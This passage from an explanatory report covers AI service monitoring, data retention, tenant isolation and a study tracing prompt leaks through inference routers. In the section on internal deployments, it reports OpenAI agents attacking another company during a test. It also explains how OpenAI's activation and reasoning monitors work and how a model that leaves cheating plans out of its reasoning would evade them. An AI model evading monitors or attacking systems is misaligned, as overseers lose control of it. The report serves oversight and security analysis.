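| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2 per cent | 33.7 per cent |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These are counts of recorded actions, which makes them better evidence than a general impression that the tool has got worse. But they come from one user's work on four projects, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. The user had lost the detailed logs for most of January, so the baseline covers only two weeks. In March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, on a wider range of projects. Some of the change may reflect different work and less supervision per session.

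The audit's explanation, a reduction in Claude's reasoning, is less well supported than its counts because Claude Code had hidden that reasoning from the files since early March. The audit therefore estimated the reasoning's length from the length of an attached code, the signature; the two lengths had matched closely while both were visible. It also inferred from differences between hours of the day that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to load, but the hour with by far the longest estimated reasoning had only 13 samples.

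Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He pointed to two other changes: Claude Code had begun letting the model decide how long to reason on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, and had lowered the default effort in early March. The February change fits the audit's timing better than anything in Anthropic's later account, because the decline in reading began in mid-February, weeks before the default changed. Cherny said that the company had evaluated both changes carefully. No published test shows whether the February change harmed this kind of work.

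The audit's data can support only part of InfoQ's statement that the symptoms in the audit align closely with the three causes Anthropic identified. The data end six days after the caching fault began and two weeks before the brevity instruction, so they provide little evidence about the fault and none about the instruction.

The audit asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with each answer, even if the reasoning stays hidden. A customer who logged that number for a fixed set of tasks could notice a lower reasoning default or shorter reasoning within days, without seeing other people's conversations or waiting for the company to investigate.

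## Monitoring use and keeping records

Operators monitor how well a service is working separately from what people use it for. Monitoring the service covers delays, errors and load, and hardly any of it requires the text of a conversation. Counts of reasoning tokens can help with this, but they don't show what people use the service for. Monitoring use covers prompts, answers and the actions a model takes through its tools, which a program or a person has to read.

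To monitor the service, engineers measure how many requests are waiting on each replica, how full its key-value cache is, how long users wait for the first token and how many requests fail. Averages can hide long delays that affect a small share of requests. If 980 of 1,000 requests get their first token after half a second and the other 20 after 30 seconds, the average is a tolerable 1.1 seconds. Engineers therefore also watch the 99th percentile, the delay within which 99 of every 100 requests get their first token, which here is 30 seconds.

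All these numbers can look normal while somebody misuses the service. If a fraudster got the shop's parcel assistant to write scam emails, the replies would still arrive on time and the error rate would not change.

### From a filter to a suspension

Monitoring of use usually narrows the traffic down in steps:

1. An automatic filter scores each prompt and answer. It blocks the worst, and it can let doubtful ones through with a flag.
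2. A second program looks for patterns across an account's requests, and across accounts that seem to belong together because they share a payment card, for example.
3. A trained reviewer reads what remains, with enough context to tell a chemistry teacher from a poisoner.
4. The company asks the customer for an explanation, sends a warning, or suspends the account.

The second step catches misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that each look like ordinary programming. This step can also reveal a stolen API key. If the shop's key is normally used for 200 parcel questions a day and one night is used for 50,000 requests about other companies' networks, the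 change is obvious only to someone who has a record of the key's normal use.

Businesses that resell a model make this step harder. All the shop's customers reach the model through one key, so the provider sees a single account and may have to choose between ignoring a fraudster and cutting off the whole shop. OpenAI's API accepts a scrambled code for each end user, which lets the provider tell them apart without learning their names. The shop can also keep its own logs, and it knows better than any provider which parcel questions are normal.

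### Why most flags are wrong

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter will be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) = 0.9 per cent

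If the company suspended every flagged account automatically, it would punish about 100 innocent customers for each guilty one. Reviewers would need 841 hours to spend five minutes on each flag.

A second filter can check the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. Only about one conversation in a thousand reaches this filter, so the operator can use a larger and slower model. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

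| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9 per cent | 841 hours |
| Both filters | 90 | 100 | 47 per cent | 16 hours |

The two filters together miss ten harmful conversations, five more than the first alone. The extra misses are worth accepting because two or three people can then read all the flags in a day.

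The calculation assumes that the filters make independent errors, which is optimistic. The same innocent text, such as a poisoning scene in a thriller, can easily trigger two filters trained on similar examples. If the second filter wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless conversations that reach it, 2,000 false flags remain and only about 4 per cent of all remaining flags are correct.

Counting flags per account can help even more than a second filter. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of those accounts produced all the harmful ones. The operator reviews an account only after three flags from the first filter. Each guilty account gets nine or ten flags. An innocent account has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of reaching three, so reviewers will usually see only the ten guilty accounts.

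This method also depends on the filter's errors being independent. A novelist or a security researcher may trigger the filter every day, while a careful attacker will spread the work over many accounts. But the method needs only a record of earlier flags, so an operator can use it without storing any conversations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic store

OpenAI keeps two kinds of records about use of its API. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and filter results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Application state is the data a feature needs in order to work, such as an uploaded file. A saved conversation remains until the customer deletes it, so OpenAI may hold some of a customer's text for longer than the 30-day limit on abuse logs.

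Anthropic's pages describe its default data retention in two ways. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its rules and features that store data for longer. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. Both can be true if deletion usually happens quickly, but a cautious customer would plan for 30 days of retention. Neither company trains models on API customers' data without their permission.

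The exception is for Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required conversations with them to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* first listed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the most recent additions, on 9 November, were the 5.2 versions. Automated systems check the stored conversations. By default no Anthropic employee can read them, and Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to do so, for example after a conversation is flagged. It records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Customers have to trust that Anthropic follows these internal rules, though some can get a log of who has looked at their data.

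### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers once a request is finished. Both companies offer it to business customers, subject to approval. OpenAI also offers a weaker version, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but allows features to store it. Customers with either arrangement become responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

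The promise has more exceptions than its name suggests. Suppose the shop has zero data retention with Anthropic and uses a model that is not on the Covered list:

| What happens | What Anthropic may keep |
|---|---|
| The assistant answers a parcel question | The safety filter's result, but not the text |
| The shop sends 5,000 old conversations for overnight batch processing | The batch, for 29 days |
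| The shop uploads its delivery rules as a file | The file, until the shop deletes it or it expires |
| An employee tries out a prompt in Anthropic's web console | The text, under the ordinary terms |
| A safety system flags a conversation | The prompts and answers, for up to two years |

Anthropic's API gives no warning when a customer with zero data retention uses a feature outside that arrangement. If the customer submits a batch, for example, the API accepts and stores it. For customers with health records, requests fail with an error if they use a feature that the customer's agreement does not cover. Anthropic could presumably offer the same block to customers with zero data retention, and an engineer might well prefer a failed request to an accidental month of storage.

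Under zero retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules (first row of the table). A record that an account triggered a weapons filter on a given day reveals something about the customer, even without the text that triggered it.

OpenAI's list of exceptions differs slightly. It keeps any image that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews it, because the law requires the company to report such images. Encrypted key-value caches can stay on the machine with the chips for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's provider applies its own retention rules. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer. One alternative, Safety Retention, lets it store and read text that its classifiers flag, after telling the customer in writing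 that the model has lost its exemption.

A company that buys zero retention should therefore list the features and models its staff use and check each against the provider's table. It also has to repeat the check for new accounts, since Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation.

### Who watches a model sold through a cloud

The company that runs the model normally also does the monitoring. When Anthropic operates Claude itself, including in Foundry, it is the data processor, which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider is the processor and its terms apply. Two customers who use the same Claude model and pay the same cloud company can therefore have different companies reading their flagged conversations.

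This division is less clear for the Covered Models. According to Anthropic, the stored data stays in AWS when a customer uses these models through Bedrock. But according to the AWS documentation described earlier, AWS passes prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Anthropic. Both statements might be true if Anthropic's systems analyse the text without keeping a copy, but a bank that needs to know whose staff could see its prompts should get the answer in writing from both companies.

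The three cloud providers monitor the other models they run in different ways. In 2025 Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's models on Azure let it keep text for up to 30 days and give authorised staff access to investigate suspected abuse. Google's terms let it log suspicious prompts, and Amazon described its checks on Bedrock as automatic, with no human review. Providers revise such terms often, so the last three rows of the table are a better guide to how the approaches differ than to current contracts.

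| Service | Who monitors use | Text stored by default | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Exemption with OpenAI's approval |
| Claude run by Anthropic, including in Foundry | Anthropic | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for Covered Models | Exemption with Anthropic's approval; temporary for Covered Models |
| Claude on Bedrock or Google's managed service | Cloud provider; Anthropic's part is unclear for Covered Models | Cloud provider's terms; at least 30 days for Covered Models | Cloud provider's terms; temporary for Covered Models |
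| OpenAI's models on Azure, 2025 | Microsoft | Up to 30 days for abuse review | Exemption with Microsoft's approval |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, 2025 | Google | Suspicious prompts, for a limited time | Exemption on request |
| Models on Bedrock, 2025 | Amazon, automatically | None | Not needed |

When an inference provider runs a model with published weights, only that provider can watch for misuse. When users run the weights themselves on rented chips, usually nobody watches for misuse. The owner of the chips can see how much power and network capacity a customer uses, but this reveals little about the conversations.

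### Monitoring models inside their developer

Developers use their models for months before releasing them to customers, often with fewer restrictions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers commonly test versions that lack the usual refusals. A dishonest employee could misuse such a version, and a model with access to the company's code could do damage without human help.

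OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments without live internet access. Employees use the model for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get access during external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" examine these decisions, which leaves open how many it sees. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

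OpenAI's protections change between a model's training and its use by employees. A model in training can do little harm if the isolation holds. But employees may connect a model to the internet, the company's message system and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own training and on live monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions.

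OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal deployments that use tools. It says it stopped relying on isolation alone because of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another company during a test. The monitoring it describes covers the riskiest uses, since a model without tools can only write text. But some settings remain unmonitored, and these might include an employee asking a model without tools for advice on stealing the weights.

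Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring worked in August. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates. If they detect something worrying, automated investigators review the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

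On that timetable, an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. At 50 tokens a second, it would produce 180,000 tokens in that time, enough for many actions. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of the command, so most of the delay lies in deciding whether an alarm is real. The false-alarm rate therefore affects safety as well as the reviewers' workload.

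The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. Some of the monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning includes a plan to cheat, a monitor can detect it, but if training teaches the model to leave the plan out, the monitor can check only the model's actions. OpenAI tests for this during training and again before deployment.

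Outsiders can't yet confirm any of these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, will assess monitoring at OpenAI, with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, will get records of flagged behaviour and judge whether the safeguards would catch a model that secretly worked against its developer. These are useful checks on training and on the models, but less direct evidence about how OpenAI's staff use models day to day.

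The company's recent past also gives reason for doubt. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report in DT Next, two employees told executives months before the July incident that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously. Its new system may well be better, but the people who respond to the alarms still work for executives who want to release models on time.

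### Oversight without stored conversations

Storing every prompt from a developer's internal use raises few objections, because the prompts belong to the company. Customers' prompts are more sensitive, since a law firm's contain privileged material and a hospital's contain medical records. Hackers can steal anything a provider stores, and courts can demand it. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the 30-day rule for Fable 5 put off some business customers.

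But deleting records makes some investigations impossible. If the police report a fraud a week later, the provider can't look up what the fraudster asked or find other accounts that sent similar requests. It also can't run an improved filter over last month's traffic. Customers may suffer too, because a company contesting a false flag can't point to the provider's records. Similarly, Anthropic's search for the faults of 2025 was slower because its engineers could not freely search recent answers.

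How much storage is justified depends on how much serious misuse can be detected only across several requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue, plausibly, that this matters more as models take on longer tasks. Neither OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) nor Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports how many cases instant filters missed but stored data revealed. With that number, a customer could weigh the benefit of storing data for 30 days against the risk.

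Both announcements propose taking control of the stored text away from the developer. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems search them for patterns. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem. Its staff don't see the text, even if the systems flag it, unless the customer shares it to appeal or to help an investigation. In another version, OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys.

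Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work in much the same way. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic, and flags go to the customer's security team. More than 100 companies helped design the safeguards, including large banks whose rules limit who may see certain information. Anthropic plans to introduce them in phases from autumn 2026. Until they are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications, although instant filters still check every request.

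Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the protection is equivalent to zero retention. This fairly describes what Anthropic holds, but as The Stack notes, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. That leaves a copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand, and the customer also has to trust the program that reads it.

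Storing the data is fairly easy. A bank with a million conversations a day, each of 8,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token, would accumulate about 960 gigabytes in 30 days. Finding people to handle the flags is harder. A bank has a security team for this, but at the parcel shop the flag might go to the same employee who wrote the system prompt.

Flags sent to the customer are also of little use if the customer is the one misusing the model. An honest company would want to act on a warning about a stolen key or a rogue employee, but a front company set up for hacking would ignore it. OpenAI's design handles this better in theory, because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can act on them. Anthropic keeps its power to enforce its rules, but its announcement doesn't specify which flags it also receives.

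An operator could also check conversations before deleting them and keep only the results. For example, it could hold each conversation for an hour, run the slower second filter, store a score and delete the text. The operator could still count flags per account, as in the earlier example. This would not help against an attacker whose requests all score as harmless, because the words that connect them would be gone.

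Operators can also study use in aggregate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that does this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model write a description of each remaining group. Analysts can then see, for example, that many people ask for help with job applications, without reading any individual request. Anthropic used the tool to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

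Clio still needs access to the text during the analysis. It also discards small groups to protect individuals, so it is better at finding a thousand spammers than one person who asks once how to make a weapon.

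## Protecting prompts on shared machines and through intermediaries

Even an operator that deletes every conversation immediately has the text in memory while the model answers, on chips shared with other customers. If the request came through a router or reseller, other companies have handled the text too. The privacy of a prompt therefore depends on the software that keeps customers' data apart and on every company along the route. A 2026 study by the security company Dragos showed how to test such routes from outside and found leaks on several.

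### What tenants share

Tenants on the same replica share its chips, and the engine may advance 190 of their conversations in one decode step with no physical barrier between them. The engine keeps a list of which cache blocks belong to which conversation and lets each conversation read only its own blocks. If an error in that list gave a conversation the wrong block, the model would compute one customer's answer from another customer's text. OpenAI had a related failure in March 2023, when a bug in the software for a different shared cache showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

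An intruder who can run code on a server can read the requests it is processing. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes how an attacker gained this access through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source serving engine. NEAR AI sells a confidential mode that uses hardware to hide data from the machine's owner, but this doesn't help when the flaw is in the program that handles the data. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests on that server, including confidential ones. The attacker also reached a system behind a chat feature that NEAR AI had already marked for retirement, and downloaded the account details of about 100 users.

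An operator can separate customers more strictly by giving each one a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, or a whole physical machine. But the operator then loses the savings from batching different customers' conversations together.

Encryption protects the text as it travels from one company to the next, but each company decrypts it before passing it on. Even when traffic is encrypted, an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of the pieces in which an answer arrives. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that Microsoft used such traffic to tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. In a laboratory test, the attack, called Whisper Leak, had a success rate of over 98 per cent for models from several companies. An internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network could try this. A service can obscure the pattern by adding random padding to each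 piece.

Logs from all tenants often go into one store, where only account labels and permissions separate them. In January 2025 a researcher at the security company Wiz found, within minutes, a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and API secrets that anyone could open without a password, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* describes a similar mistake at 302.ai, a company that resells access to many models. Its public storage held more than 144,000 chat logs, including some from other companies' customer support assistants, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai.

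### How response times reveal a cached prompt

Prefix caching makes the first token of an answer arrive sooner. If the engine reuses stored results across customers, a customer who gets a fast response can infer that somebody else recently sent the same opening text.

On the eight-chip machine described earlier, processing 5,000 tokens takes roughly a fifth of a second, and a cache hit saves most of that. Network delays can vary by as much, so a single fast response is weak evidence of a cache hit, and an attacker has to compare many responses. The attacker also has to guess the text exactly from the beginning and reach the replica that holds the stored results before the engine reuses the memory. An attacker therefore cannot recover a letter whose contents are unknown. The risk is greater when a prompt follows a known template with one unknown detail, such as the name on a standard medical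 form, because the attacker can try the likely names one by one.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for this in autumn 2024. They sent a long prompt of random letters, which no other customer would have sent, then timed the responses to prompts with the same opening and to prompts with new random openings. A statistical test showed whether the two sets of times differed by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with the matching prompts sent from the same account, a colleague's account and an account at a different organisation.

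Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 services, and seven of those eight shared a cache between organisations. OpenAI was one of the seven, but the team found the sharing in an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, and not in its chat models. The team owned all the accounts and read no real customer's prompt, so the audit showed that a leak was possible but not that anyone had exploited it. The team told the companies before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations, so the counts describe the services as they were in 2024.

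The remedy is to keep a separate cache for each customer. In vLLM, an operator can include a secret value for each customer in the hash that identifies a cache block, so identical text from two customers never matches.

Separate caches cost little in most cases. For the eight-chip machine and the 1,600-token opening in the earlier example, the result depends on how many conversations each customer has:

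| Arrangement | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|
| One copy of the opening for everyone | 238 |
| One copy per customer, ten conversations each | 232 |
| One copy per customer, one conversation each | 190 |

The loss is about 3 per cent if each customer has ten conversations and 20 per cent if every conversation belongs to a different customer. The engine also has to process the opening once per customer. A provider could still share cached text that it wrote itself and gives to everyone, since a cache hit on that text reveals nothing about any customer. It could also delay cached answers until they take as long as others, which still saves computing but loses the gain in speed.

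### Two million prompts with bait

Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, the chief research officer at Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services and waited to see whether anyone used what was in them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and retention settings had been ignored.

Each prompt contained a unique web link, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account. Security engineers call such bait canary tokens. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so when somebody opened a link or tried a key, he could look up which request it came from, when he had sent it and by which route.

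Of the two sorts of bait, the key provides stronger evidence than the link, because an attempt to log in with somebody else's key is much harder to explain innocently. Software can open a link for harmless reasons, such as checking it for viruses, and Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links after a request.

The method misses anyone who copies prompts and leaves the bait alone. It can also miss rare leaks. If a route leaks a share r of its requests, and whoever gets them tries every secret, the chance that n test requests reveal it is

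chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, which draws on the Dragos text, says the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes by studying error messages and image requests. Hundreds of these routes included a system the team could not identify. If two million prompts were spread evenly, each route would receive 1,000. That would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a leak that affects 0.3 per cent of a route's requests, but only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting one that affects 0.01 per cent. The number of leaks Dragos found is therefore a minimum.

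### Locating the leak

When someone uses a secret placed in a test request, the tester learns which request leaked but not which company on its route leaked it. To find out, the tester can send matching requests, each with its own secret, along routes that share some companies but not others. Suppose a router can send requests to host P, which runs the model itself, or to host Q, which forwards them to the model's developer. Besides sending requests through the router, the tester sends them directly to P and Q, and to a host R that forwards to the same developer.

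| Route | Leak at the router | Leak at P | Leak at Q | Leak at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, then P | Used | Used | | |
| Router, then Q, then developer | Used | | Used | Used |
| P directly | | Used | | |
| Q, then developer | | | Used | Used |
| R, then developer | | | | Used |

Each column shows where secrets would turn up if that company were the only one leaking. The patterns all differ, so the tester can tell the four cases apart. Without the last route, a leak at Q would look the same as one at the developer. Since a leak may affect only some requests, the tester needs to send enough requests on each route before treating an empty cell as evidence.

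Moore used this comparison to trace repeated visits to links he had included in requests to models made by MiniMax, a Chinese developer. *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report in The Standard, states that somebody or something in Singapore opened the links two to three days after he sent them through various providers, but only when those providers had forwarded the requests to MiniMax's own cloud. The links stayed unopened when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves. This points to MiniMax's service as the source and rules out the model's weights and the router.

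Investigators can narrow the search further by checking when each stolen request was made and what happened to it. At one breached host, the stolen prompts included some that the host had rejected before they reached a model. Moore concluded that the thief was copying requests where they entered the host's systems, because a thief who could read only the chips' memory would never have seen the rejected prompts.

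### Three breached hosts

Dragos found signs of a breach at three or more companies that host models, but did not name them. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), none of the three knew until the researchers told them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July.

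In the worst case, thieves took about 200 of the AWS keys in the second half of October. During a few short periods, they copied every request Dragos sent to that host, and they tested some keys within hours. They eventually made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the stolen keys. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, and tried to add their own users, which would have let them return after the owner cancelled the key.

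The host processed the test prompts alongside ordinary traffic, so the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, as Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports. Nobody has published how many. Some of the requests stolen at the other two hosts were marked for zero retention, but a thief inside the system can copy a request as it passes through, so the theft doesn't prove those hosts had stored them.

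### Resellers and ignored settings

Some of the prompts reached strangers without any break-in. On one marketplace, anyone with access to a model can resell it, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. A seller who switches on ordinary request logging can then read and keep the prompts. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different sellers and noted which sellers had received the planted secrets that somebody later used. The sellers he traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the bait logins one at a time. Dragos did not name the marketplace or say that it belonged to OpenRouter.

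Retention settings also failed to protect requests that went to MiniMax. From July to October, its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the marking drew attention, because marked requests may have gone to different hosts.

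MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security system had collected links from forwarded requests and opened some of them to check for threats. Those checks could explain the visits from Singapore. The company said it had ended the practice and deleted the stored addresses, had not kept full conversations, and had found no sign that anyone else had received the requests it examined. But the system had kept part of a request that the customer had asked nobody to keep, and a stranger can sometimes open a private document with only its link.

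MiniMax's statement did not explain two other findings. One bait link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link, probably the same one, that somebody in China opened 24 days after Moore had sent it. This could have happened because a security team was discussing a suspicious address or because an employee was reading customers' prompts. Moore also saw attempts to download private code mentioned in the prompts. These attempts began after the collection of links seemed to stop on 22 October, and it is not known who made them.

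Many of the affected customers had no contract with MiniMax. According to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first service that receives a request. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, said it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data out of China. It has since stopped forwarding requests and told customers to treat any secret they sent to three of the models as exposed.

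Dragos sells security services and published the study on its own blog, so some caution is reasonable. But MiniMax confirmed that it had opened links, and three hosting companies have described failures of their own.

### What three hosts disclosed

Together AI, Phala and Novita each published an account in November. The technology site Enter.co, citing the security news site BleepingComputer, summarises them:

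| Company | What happened, by its own account | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some from June and July for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained credentials from its virtual machines | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 requests sent through OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
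| Novita | A wrong routing setting sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some MiniMax requests from 28 May to 11 November |

Different precautions would have helped in each case. Together AI could not have lost the samples if it had not stored them. Deleting stored prompts would have done little for Phala's customers, because the attacker controlled a server that was processing live requests. Nobody broke into Novita, but an error there sent some requests elsewhere for five and a half months. A customer who had chosen Novita because it ran MiniMax's model itself would have had no sign of this.

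These three companies may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached. Phala's dates fit the theft of keys in late October, and Together AI's account also involves an outsider. Novita describes a misdirected request and no intruder. If Novita's account is complete, at least one of the breached hosts is not among these three companies.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, sent traffic to all three companies. In its notice of 22 November, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so the number is not a count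 of failures.

The notice doesn't name the three removed providers. It links to posts by Together AI, Phala and Novita in a separate list of security announcements, and adds that not all affected providers have posted publicly. Enter.co and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, both relaying BleepingComputer, report that these three were the ones removed. That may be correct, but Network Security Magazine points out that nothing in the notice connects the disclosures with the removals, and according to the anoni.net community, OpenRouter had still not named the removed providers by 1 December.

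OpenRouter plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, check whether hosts forward requests to third parties, and require evidence before it restores an endpoint's status. This would be a real improvement if the tests look like ordinary traffic, because a host that can recognise them could handle them properly and keep mistreating other requests. OpenRouter also sees only what happens to its own requests, so its customers still have reason to run some checks themselves.

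### Checks that a customer can run

The parcel shop could begin by specifying which provider handles its prompts. A router often chooses among many hosts by price or availability by default, but a customer can name the ones it accepts. On OpenRouter, a customer can also restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints or exclude hosts that may store data. Switching off training in the account settings protects prompts less, since a host that doesn't train on them may still keep them.

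Using only one host makes the service less reliable. If a host is available 99 per cent of the time, the shop's assistant is down for about seven hours a month. With two such hosts that fail independently, it is down for about four minutes a month, so a short list of approved hosts is a sensible compromise. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the router and any reseller. If the shop ran a model on its own computer, its prompts would stay in the building, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running a model locally makes sense for most teams only with their most sensitive work.

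Next, the shop can put a different fake credential for each host in test prompts that resemble real ones, and set an alarm for any use. The company Thinkst offers such tokens free. About 60 test requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that leaks one request in twenty, if whoever gets the text tries the credential. The fake credential should belong to an empty account with no permissions, separate from the shop's real accounts, because thieves who got Dragos's keys tried to use them to run services. The shop should also keep fake credentials out of live conversations, where the assistant might repeat them to a customer.

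Bait reveals a leak only after it has happened, so the shop should also strip secrets before a prompt leaves its own systems. A filter can remove keys that have a recognisable format. Cybernews' *Thousands of secrets are slipping into GitHub through AI coding agents* explains that filters often miss ordinary passwords, because a password typed into a command can look like any other word. It is safer to keep live credentials where the model can't read them. The shop can also replace each customer's name and address with a placeholder and put the real details back when the reply arrives. If a host reports a breach, the shop should replace any credential that went through that host, even if nobody seems to have used the credential.

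Finally, the shop can ask its provider for the full list of data processors, including hosts that forward requests to a model's developer and suppliers of logging and analytics. For each company, the shop needs to know whether it sees readable text, what it keeps and whether the retention setting applies to it. The list should also include suppliers that never see a prompt. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that in November 2025 an attacker took names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. Mixpanel told OpenAI of the intrusion on 9 November but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November, so the shop can also ask how quickly each supplier must report a breach and identify whose data it involved.

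## Checking which model is really running

Bait in a prompt can show where the text went, but not which model answered it. A host that charges for Llama 3.1 70B could run the 8B version instead and read 16 GB of weights rather than 140 GB. It could also compress the right model more than it admits, switch to another model when it is busy, or add a hidden system prompt. The customer sees only text, and fluent answers from different models look much alike.

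Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues gave three models from other developers a system prompt that called them Llama, which made their answers about their identity much less reliable. Even without such a prompt, models could usually name only their family and developer, and their answers about size or number format were right less than 5 per cent of the time.

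Token counts are another easily obtained clue, because models that split text the same way produce the same token count for a given prompt. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this with 4,320 requests. Matching counts indicated that two endpoints split text the same way, but the counts alone did not reliably show whether two models belonged to the same family.

### Why identical requests get different answers

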